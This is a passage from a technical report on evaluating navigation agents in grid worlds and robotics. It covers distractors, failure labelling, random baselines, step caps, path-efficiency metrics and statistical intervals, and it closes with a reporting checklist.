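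Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the gem and the star. But some shapes and colours had more influence than others. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. In the model the researchers fitted to all the agents, crosses had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black, the colour of the walls, 1.6. The gem may have been a weak shape like the diamond, but this is a guess because these mazes had no yellow objects or stars.

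The same model suggests how a distractor in the training data can help. It gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value, $v$. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the probability of reaching $a$ is

$$P_a = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a red diamond. In the simplest version of the model, where features don't affect one another, a training step changes the three values in proportion to

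$$\text{cross: } 1 - P_g, \qquad \text{diamond: } -P_d, \qquad \text{red: } 1 - P_g - P_d,$$

where $P_g$ and $P_d$ are the chances of reaching the goal and the distractor. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the value of crosses rises by 0.5 units and that of diamonds falls by 0.4, while the value of red rises by only 0.1. Without the diamond, red would have gained as much as the cross. A distractor that shares the goal's colour thus teaches the agent that colour is not enough.

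Some of this should carry over to offline agents. If every recording shows a walk to a yellow gem in an otherwise empty maze, "go to yellow things" and "go to gems" predict the same actions and rewards. Neither behaviour cloning nor a value-based method can distinguish the two rules from such data, so which one the agent learns depends on the network. More recordings of the same kind won't help, but recordings of an expert passing a yellow star on its way to the gem will.

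The exact preferences may not carry over to offline agents, since they could depend on the learning method as well as the network. Brown and Young used one method and one network design, with one training run per agent. They found that agents trained on two goals in succession kept part of their preference for the first. This should affect an offline agent only if it trains in stages, because an agent that sees all its recordings in random order has no first goal.

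An online agent can walk to the star and find that it brings no reward, but an offline agent trained on expert recordings never sees this. Pessimistic value estimates may keep a value-based offline agent from overrating the star, while an agent that imitates the expert only needs to see which object the expert chose.

In BabyAI, the instruction names the goal, so an agent that has learned what the words mean can tell the goal from the distractors. A designer can test whether it has learned them by placing two distractors at the same distance from the start, one with the goal's colour and one with its shape. An agent that ignores shape, for example, will tend to go to the distractor with the goal's colour.

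### Changes to the picture

An agent that sees through a camera may fail because the scene looks different, even if every route and object is the same. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) tested this with V-D4RL, a set of offline datasets for training simulated walking robots from images. The tasks involve walking and running, so they test perception with very little navigation.

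The researchers added visual distractions to some of the recorded images. The distractions didn't affect the robots' movements, so the recorded actions stayed the same. The agents learned from a mixture of original and altered images, then were tested on new distractions of the same severity.

The agent Offline DV2 learns a model of how the world changes and trains inside it, with a penalty where the model is uncertain. It coped fairly well with new distractions, especially mild and moderate ones. DrQ+BC, which combines value estimates with behaviour cloning, handled the distractions it had trained on almost perfectly but did much worse with new ones, even though its training already included altered copies of the images. Lu and colleagues attribute Offline DV2's advantage to its world model, which learns from images as well as rewards.

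The comparison between the two agents is weak, however. Offline DV2 learned to walk from 100,000 random steps, while DrQ+BC learned to run with a different robot from a million steps of medium and expert quality. Without distractions they scored 28.7 and 79.1 out of 100. The results show what share of its own score each agent kept, and an agent that performs poorly to begin with has less to lose. Training both agents on the same recordings of the same robot would show whether the world model is responsible for the difference.

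Grid worlds can have visual distractors too, because a MiniGrid agent receives the colour of each tile as a number. If every wall in the recordings is grey, a blue wall gives the network a combination of numbers it has never received. If the designer repaints the walls and changes nothing else, any consistent drop in success must come from perception. Repainting would not affect the four-legged robot, which uses laser beams instead of a camera.

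### Clutter around a robot arm

Real clutter usually combines all three difficulties, so finding out which one matters most requires a close look at the failures. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures of simulated robot arms that had to pick up a named object from among others. The five main agents are large networks trained on DROID, a collection of recorded robot demonstrations. They got no training on the test scenes, so the test is zero-shot, although the arm doesn't have to navigate.

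The five agents had low overall success rates, from 3 to 18 percent. Each agent's rate fell by more than half when the number of distractors close to the target rose from none to five or more. TiPToP, which plans its movements and uses a separate network to interpret the scene, succeeded almost twice as often as the best of the five agents but also did worse in clutter.

The researchers labelled 611 attempts by three of the agents:

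| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched no object | 177 | 29% |
| Reached the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26% |
| Went to the wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| Success | 92 | 15% |
| Hit another object on the way to the right one | 26 | 4% |

Only about a quarter of all attempts involve the wrong object. But when Guru and colleagues compared scenes with at most one nearby object to more crowded ones, wrong objects explained almost the entire drop in success. An agent that often misses its grip does so in tidy scenes too, so the most common failure overall can be different from the one that clutter causes.

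Objects blocking the arm seem to matter little here, since only 26 attempts failed because the arm hit something on the way to the right object. But the labels may understate this effect, because an attempt counted as "wrong object" if the gripper touched another object, even without grasping it. An arm heading for the right object could therefore get this label if it knocked into a neighbouring cup and never reached its target.

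The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 396 DROID recordings, only 9 percent had five or more objects near the target. The three agents also tended to succeed in the same scenes. All three succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5 or 6 expected if their successes were unrelated. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that shared training data matters more than the design of the network. But some scenes are easier than others, which would produce an overlap whatever data the agents had learned from. Retraining one of the agents on recordings with more clutter would be a better test.

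These results are probably relevant to real robots as well. Across five agents, success rates in the simulator and on real arms had a correlation of 0.79, and the agents ranked in the same order in both settings.

### Recording why an episode failed

A grid-world simulator knows where everything is at each step, so a researcher can label failures automatically. These rules are one possibility for a task in which the agent has to go to an object:

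| Label | Rule | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The agent picks up a distractor, or stops in front of one for five steps, before it reaches the goal | Goal identification |
| Blocked | In the last 20 steps, the agent tries to move forward at least 10 times and fails at least half of them | Route finding or recovery |
| Wandering | The agent runs out of time and neither of the other rules applies | Search or memory |

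The rules should match the way episodes end. A MiniGrid agent can bump into a wall many times, but the four-legged robot's episode ends after one collision, so for the robot "blocked" would have to mean a collision.

A wandering agent may never see the goal, or it may see the goal and walk away. These are different problems, so the log should include the first step at which the goal comes into view and the shortest remaining route at every step. If the agent gets within two tiles of a visible goal and then leaves, it probably didn't recognise the goal.

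Some episodes fit two failure labels. An agent that keeps pushing against a red box in a gap may be treating the box as the goal or trying to get past it. To tell which, the researcher can rerun the episode twice, once with a plain wall in place of the box and once with the box moved to a corner. If the agent gets stuck at the wall, it has trouble finding another route. If it follows the box into the corner, it has mistaken the box for the goal.

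A visual change has no label of its own, since an agent that misreads the picture may wander, get stuck or go to the wrong object. Only a comparison with the original room can reveal it. For this reason, the researcher should run every layout with and without the distractors and count each label as a share of all episodes, not just of failures. Here is an invented example with 250 layouts:

| Outcome | Without distractors | With distractors |
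|---|---|---|
| Success | 225 | 150 |
| Wrong object | 0 | 60 |
| Blocked | 0 | 10 |
| Wandering | 25 | 30 |

The distractors cause 75 more failures, and wrong objects account for 60 of them. Wandering makes up 30 percent of the failures in the cluttered rooms, but most of it also occurred without the distractors.

Labelling is harder when only video is available, as with many real robots. Guru and colleagues asked several vision-language models, which interpret images and text, to sort the robot arms' attempts into the five outcomes. The best model was right 52 percent of the time on average. It labelled only 12 of the 92 successes correctly and mislabelled 62 as failed grasps. Until such models improve, a person should check at least a random sample of the labels, including some attempts labelled as successes.

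## How can a success rate mislead?

Even if a researcher labels every failure correctly, a success rate can misrepresent how well an agent navigates. An agent may score high because the step limit is generous or the layouts are easy, or low because some layouts are impossible to solve or the recorded training data has a gap. One agent may also outscore another by several percentage points through luck.

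### Compared with acting at random

An agent that reaches the goal in 30 percent of new mazes may be doing no better than one that acts at random. The random floor is the random agent's score on the same layouts under the same rules.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured this floor for eight Procgen games. Keshari trained six agents per game with PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. A random agent then played the same selection of levels. The trained agents scored clearly above the floor on new levels in five games, and the results were inconclusive in Bigfish and Bossfight.

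In Heist, the trained agents completed about 29 percent of the new levels and the random agent about 32 percent. A second group of agents, trained for 25 million steps, scored 6.94 out of 10 on the training levels, compared with 4.42 for the first group. On new levels the second group scored 3.00, slightly below the random agent's 3.15, so what they had learned did not measurably carry over.

In the offline Heist tests by Mediratta and colleagues, behavioral cloning completed 24 percent of new levels, Decision Transformer 18 percent and IQL 6 percent. All three scores are below Keshari's score for a random agent. The two studies may differ in their levels and test rules, so the comparison doesn't prove that the offline agents were worse than random. Testing a random agent in the same setup would have taken only minutes and settled the question.

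A random agent is also easy to beat. Keshari suggests stricter references, such as the best single action repeated forever or an agent trained without seeing the screen. The Dodgeball agents did clearly better than a random agent on new levels, but they scored -0.02 on a scale where an agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 0 and the best possible agent about 1. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps its left hand on the wall would be another useful reference.

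### Sampled and most probable actions

Many agents assign a probability to each action. During a test, the researcher can sample actions from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampled actions, about five times the floor of 1.17. The same agents scored 0.60, about half the floor, when they always took the most probable action.

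The likely reason is that an agent without randomness repeats its mistakes. Suppose an agent faces a wall and gives "forward" a probability of 0.40, "turn left" 0.35 and "turn right" 0.25. If it always takes the most probable action, it stays stuck until time runs out. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it has a 94 percent chance of turning away within three steps.

Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions could explain the low scores. Several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, so an agent may split the probability of going left among three equivalent actions and end up going somewhere else. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, but the scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor. This supports repetition as the explanation but doesn't prove it. Sampling isn't always better, though. In Fruitbot, choosing the most probable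 action scored 25.79, while sampling scored 22.89.

Keshari also read the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. The eleven that test on new levels all sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, the family that includes PPO. In nine, the test code doesn't explicitly choose sampling but inherits it. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the agent. Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

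All of Keshari's agents learned online, with modest training and a bonus that keeps PPO's actions varied, but the random floor applies unchanged to offline agents. The choice between sampling an action and taking the most probable one matters for behaviour cloning, Decision Transformer and IQL's learned policy, probably most when the recordings are mixed and the network spreads its probability over several actions. It matters less for an agent like CQL in a grid world, since CQL learned to take the action with the highest value. In the junction room with a wall across the short route, IQL with $\beta = 3$ succeeded 21 percent of the time by sampling, but it would never have succeeded by always taking its most probable action.

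### Step caps

A long enough step cap turns wandering into success. Imagine a corridor in which the agent starts at a closed end and steps left or right at random. A step into the end wall leaves it where it is. Its chance of reaching the goal depends heavily on the cap:

| Distance to the goal | Step cap | Random floor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tiles | 50 | 84% |
| 20 tiles | 50 | 1% |
| 20 tiles | 200 | 30% |
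| 20 tiles | 800 | 88% |

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time in the short corridor does barely better than one that moves at random. Even when the step limit grows in proportion to the distance, from 50 to 200, the random agent's success rate falls by 54 points, because the time a random walk needs grows roughly with the square of the distance.

A tight step cap causes the opposite error, because sensible exploration can count as a failure to navigate. If the shortest route takes 60 steps and the cap is 70, an agent with a 7-by-7 view can explore one short dead end, turn back correctly and still run out of steps.

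Karthikeyan and Pant allowed the agent at most 399 steps in the 10-by-10 maze with one goal and 699 in the 19-by-19 maze. The rooms of the larger maze have 225 floor tiles instead of 36, so the cap fell from about 11 steps per tile to about 3. GenPlan was trained in each kind of maze, and its success rate fell from 62.0 percent in the smaller to 44.8 percent in the larger. The tighter cap may explain part of that drop. In another task, the agent had only 144 steps to open doors in a given order in a 13-by-13 maze.

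Researchers can avoid committing to one cap by recording the step at which each episode succeeds. A single run with a long cap then gives the success rate for every shorter cap, provided that the agent's input, such as a target return, doesn't depend on the cap. Here is an invented example, in percent:

| Steps allowed, as a multiple of the shortest route | 1.5 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
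| Agent A | 70 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Agent B | 10 | 25 | 60 | 85 |

With a cap of 30 times the shortest route, agent B looks better. The full row shows that it mostly wanders.

Another remedy is to require the agent to signal that it has arrived. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, recommend counting a success only if the agent chooses to stop near the right object. MiniGrid's "done" action could serve this purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists the oracle success rate, which counts every episode in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any point. If this rate is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the agent is reaching goals but failing to stop at them.

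### Measuring the route

The usual measure of path efficiency is success weighted by path length, or SPL, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell}{p}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest route and $p$ is the length of the route the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. The 2018 paper considers 0.5 a good score in reasonably complex environments that are new to the agent.

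Readers need the success rate as well as SPL, because SPL alone can't distinguish an agent that often fails from one that takes long routes. As *SmallPlan* (2025) illustrates, an agent that succeeds in half the episodes by the shortest route has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

Batra and colleagues list several further weaknesses of SPL, including that turning on the spot doesn't add to the path length. If a MiniGrid agent spins in a full circle before each forward move along a straight corridor, it uses five times as many actions as necessary and still gets an SPL of 1. Counting actions instead of tiles, for both $\ell$ and $p$, lowers this to 0.2. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) makes a similar point about robots, and adds that the shortest path may not be the fastest for a robot that has to slow down for tight turns.

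A detour of a given length also lowers SPL less on long routes. A six-step detour gives an efficiency of 0.63 on a 10-step route and 0.91 on a 60-step route. If an agent makes one such detour per episode, its SPL rises as the mazes grow, although it navigates no better. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing SPL between sets of episodes with very different route lengths.

The reference route should be the same for every agent. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents in Minecraft, computes it once per task with A\*, a standard shortest-path search. But finding the shortest route requires knowing the whole map, so even an ideal explorer with a partial view would score below 1. In BabyAI, the bot's route would be a fairer reference for an agent with a partial view, because the bot also has to explore the maze as it goes.

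### Differences that could be luck

In the LEAP paper's tests in a 19-by-19 maze, IQL succeeded 29.0 percent of the time and Decision Transformer 22.0 percent. How strongly this gap suggests that IQL is better depends on the number of test episodes, which Chen and colleagues do not state. They average over five random seeds, and every score in their main table is a multiple of half a percentage point. That would fit 200 episodes per score, for example 40 per seed.

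With $n$ episodes per agent, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference between two success rates is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For IQL and Decision Transformer this gives 7.0 ± 8.5 points. The table applies the same formula to other LEAP results, assuming 200 episodes each time:

| Test | Scores | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
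| 19×19 maze, trained in mazes | IQL 29.0, Decision Transformer 22.0 | 7.0 | -1.5 to 15.5 |
| 19×19 maze, trained in mazes | LEAP 42.5, MOPO 30.5 | 12.0 | 2.6 to 21.4 |
| Nine-room maze, trained in a room | IQL 65.5, LEAP 61.0 | 4.5 | -4.9 to 13.9 |
| Nine-room maze, trained in a room | LEAP 61.0, Decision Transformer 24.5 | 36.5 | 27.5 to 45.5 |

The room-to-maze test shows that LEAP beats Decision Transformer, but it is not enough to tell whether IQL beats LEAP. Each agent would need about 300 episodes for the 95 percent confidence interval around a 7-point difference, like the one in the first row, to exclude zero. The main table also compares seven agents, which makes 21 pairs on every level. Even if all seven were equally good, about one pair per level would appear to differ by the same 95 percent standard.

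These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 200 outcomes as independent. In fact a score varies for three reasons. An agent that samples its actions may succeed in a maze once and fail the next time. The test mazes may happen to be easier or harder than average. And another training run, with a different random seed, produces a different agent. If $R$ trained agents each play $K$ episodes in the same $M$ layouts, the standard error is roughly

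$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{layout}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{RMK}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one source. Take illustrative values of 8, 30 and 40 points, with five trained agents:

| Layouts | Episodes per layout and agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 200 | 6.6 points |
| 40 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.0 points |
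| 400 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.0 points |

The simple formula would give an error of 3.5 points for the first row. Repeating the same 40 mazes ten times hardly reduces the error, whereas using 400 different mazes reduces it a lot. Most of the error that remains with 400 mazes comes from having trained only five agents.

The choice of levels can also decide whether a result looks significant. Keshari compared two network designs on new Heist levels three times, using the same trained agents but a different random selection of levels each time. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Procgen selects levels at random unless the researcher fixes the seed, so someone who ran the test only once could have reached either conclusion.

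Testing all agents on the same layouts reduces this problem, as long as the analysis compares them layout by layout. Suppose two agents each play 250 mazes once. Both succeed in 43, the first alone succeeds in 30, and the second alone succeeds in 12, so their success rates are 29.2 and 22.0 percent. The formula for separate samples gives a difference of 7.2 ± 7.6 points. The paired calculation uses only the 42 mazes where the results differ and gives 7.2 ± 5.0, which is enough to favour the first agent.

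### A small gap can belong to a poor agent

An agent can have a small generalisation gap because it does badly in both training and test layouts. Suppose agent A's success rate falls from 95 percent in the training rooms to 45 percent in the test mazes, while agent B's falls from 30 percent to 25 percent. A's gap is ten times as large, but A is still the better choice for the mazes.

Dividing the gap by the training score doesn't solve this. A loses 53 percent of its score and B only 17 percent. Subtracting the random floor is more informative. If $s$ is the success rate and $f$ the floor on the same layouts, then

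$$\frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

is the share of the distance from chance to perfection that the agent has covered. Suppose the floor is 20 percent in the training rooms and 5 percent in the mazes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Training rooms | 95% | 30% |
| Test mazes | 45% | 25% |
| Absolute fall | 50 points | 5 points |
| Relative fall | 53% | 17% |
| Training rooms, adjusted for the floor | 94% | 13% |
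| Test mazes, adjusted for the floor | 42% | 21% |

After the adjustment, B does better in the mazes than in the rooms. Its score in the rooms was close to chance, which was fairly high there, and it keeps most of that score in the mazes, where chance is low. A still scores twice as high as B in the mazes. No version of the gap between room and maze scores shows this, so the test score should always be reported with the gap.

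Keshari's Heist agents show how the gap between training and new-level scores can mislead. With sampled actions, the gap grew from 1.54 after 8 million steps to 3.94 after 25 million. It grew because the training score rose while the score on new levels hardly changed, so it isn't evidence that generalisation got worse. When the agents took their most probable actions instead, the gap after 8 million steps was only 0.71, because they scored below the random floor on both sets of levels.

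### Tuning on the test layouts

If a researcher tries many settings on the test layouts and reports the best score, that score will be too high even if the settings make no difference. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each plays 100 test episodes. The best of the 20 will score about 59 percent on average. If that version then plays 100 new layouts, its expected score is 50 percent.

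Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many offline studies train an agent only on recordings but choose its settings by running it in the test environment, without saying so. Published scores therefore depend partly on how much tuning each team did. Jackson and colleagues reserve the term "zero-shot" for training a single policy offline and deploying it without any earlier interaction with the environment. By that standard, Decision Transformer is not zero-shot if researchers choose its target return by trying several in the test mazes, even though this changes no network weights.

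Jackson and colleagues address this by reporting performance as a function of the tuning budget. They train 20 agents per method, with settings drawn at random from a range that is the same for every dataset. They then simulate a researcher who has eight of these agents and a limited number of test episodes to find the best one. Repeating the simulation 500 times gives an expected score for each budget, which distinguishes a method that needs 200 episodes of tuning from one that works after five. They also cite earlier work that varied the number of online evaluations and found that behaviour cloning outperformed the other methods.

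*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TOReL, a method that chooses settings without running the agent. On one simulated walking robot, tuning by running the agent did not match TOReL within the number of episodes tested. It is less clear that TOReL would work for a maze test, since recordings from single rooms may contain little information about which settings suit mazes.

### Unequal computing time

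A planner may succeed more often only because it can search longer before each move, so success rates should be reported with planning time. Karthikeyan and Pant report that 250 test episodes in the 19-by-19 mazes took Decision Transformer 10 minutes, GenPlan 18 and LEAP 36. With one goal, their success rates were 40.0, 44.8 and 33.2 percent, respectively. GenPlan beat Decision Transformer by almost 5 percentage points but took 80 percent longer, while LEAP took the longest and had the lowest success rate.

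Total time is a crude measure because an agent that fails uses every step up to the cap, so it takes longer than one that succeeds quickly. Time per action is fairer. If a planner's search time can vary, it is best to report its success rate at several amounts of search, on the same hardware as the methods it is compared with.

### Averages over unlike levels

An average can hide which level produced the result. Chen and colleagues also tested LEAP on four Atari games, where a score of 100 means roughly human performance. LEAP averaged 132.6 and CQL 107.2, but LEAP's average includes a score of 400.9 in Breakout. Over the other three games, LEAP averaged 43.2 and CQL 72.6, so LEAP's overall lead comes entirely from Breakout.

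Success rates can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how far one level can shift the average, but the average still depends on which levels are included. If a test has four single-room levels and one maze, the five-level average is a poor measure of performance in mazes. Researchers should report every level separately and choose any weights for the average before they see the results.

Agents can also receive different inputs. If the simulator gives some agents the goal's position, an average success rate that includes them doesn't measure navigation alone.

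### Impossible and trivial layouts

A random generator can produce layouts that no agent could solve. Suppose it places an agent, a goal and 14 fixed obstacles at random in an 8-by-8 room, which has 36 floor tiles. Obstacles occupy every tile next to the goal in about 5 percent of these rooms, and every tile next to the agent in about another 5 percent. They can also shut the agent or the goal into a pocket of several tiles. Unless the generator rejects unsolvable rooms, even a perfect agent would score clearly below 90 percent, and a reader comparing that score with results from empty rooms would wrongly blame the agent for the difference.

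A shortest-path search on each layout finds the ones that are impossible to solve. If the maze has locked doors, the search must also track keys, because a route on the map may pass through a door whose key lies behind it. The researcher should remove impossible layouts before testing any agent and report how many there were.

Trivial layouts raise the success rate. A 2020 navigation challenge described by Batra and colleagues excluded episodes whose shortest route was less than 1.05 times the straight-line distance. An agent can solve many such episodes by facing the goal and walking straight ahead.

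In a nine-room maze, the start and the goal may also fall in the same room. A 10-by-10 maze has nine rooms of four tiles each, so if the generator places both at random, this happens in 3 of 35 cases, or 8.6 percent. After training in single rooms, LEAP succeeded in 10.0 percent of these mazes with closed doors, and Decision Transformer in 8.8 percent. An agent that always found a goal in its own room and never opened a door would score about the same. Reporting success rates separately for episodes with zero, one, two or more doorways on the shortest route would show whether this is what happened.

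### Goals that the recordings never visit

Sometimes a success rate is too low because of how the recording program handled the goal. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a four-room grid world of 13 by 13 tiles. Its planner, like PLDM, uses a learned model to turn pictures into numbers and searches for actions whose predicted result matches the goal.

The dataset had 200,000 recorded steps, but none started from the goal because each episode ended as soon as the agent touched it. The model therefore never learned to represent an agent standing on the goal. When Li and colleagues decoded positions from the model's representations, the error was about 0.005 tiles for ordinary tiles and 10.5 tiles for the goal. As a result, no imagined plan could end in the right place, and the planner's success rate was 0.00.

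The researchers then let the data-collecting policy walk through the goal and continue. The planner's success rate rose to 1.00 in every training run. The model had looked perfect on the usual checks before the change, and its results on them stayed the same afterward, because the checks used only states like those in the recordings.

A random agent would probably have reached the goal now and then, so a score of zero should have looked suspicious. A success rate below a random agent's usually points to a systematic fault rather than weak navigation. Counting the recorded steps that start from the goal would have revealed the fault here before training. It is mainly a risk for planners that compare predicted states with a goal, such as PLDM. Q-learning can work without data on what happens after the goal, because the target for the last step is just the final reward.

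### A reporting checklist

A report on an easy-to-hard test should include:

- the success rate on the training layouts and on each test set, with the random floor for both
- whether the agent samples its actions or takes the most probable one
- the step cap for each level, and the success rate at several smaller caps
- path efficiency, counted in actions, with the method for finding the reference route
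- the number of training runs, layouts and episodes per layout, with an interval that reflects all three
- how many settings the researcher tried, and on which layouts
- what information each agent received, and its computing time per action
- how many layouts were impossible, and how many had the start and goal in the same room
- whether the recordings include steps that start from the goal
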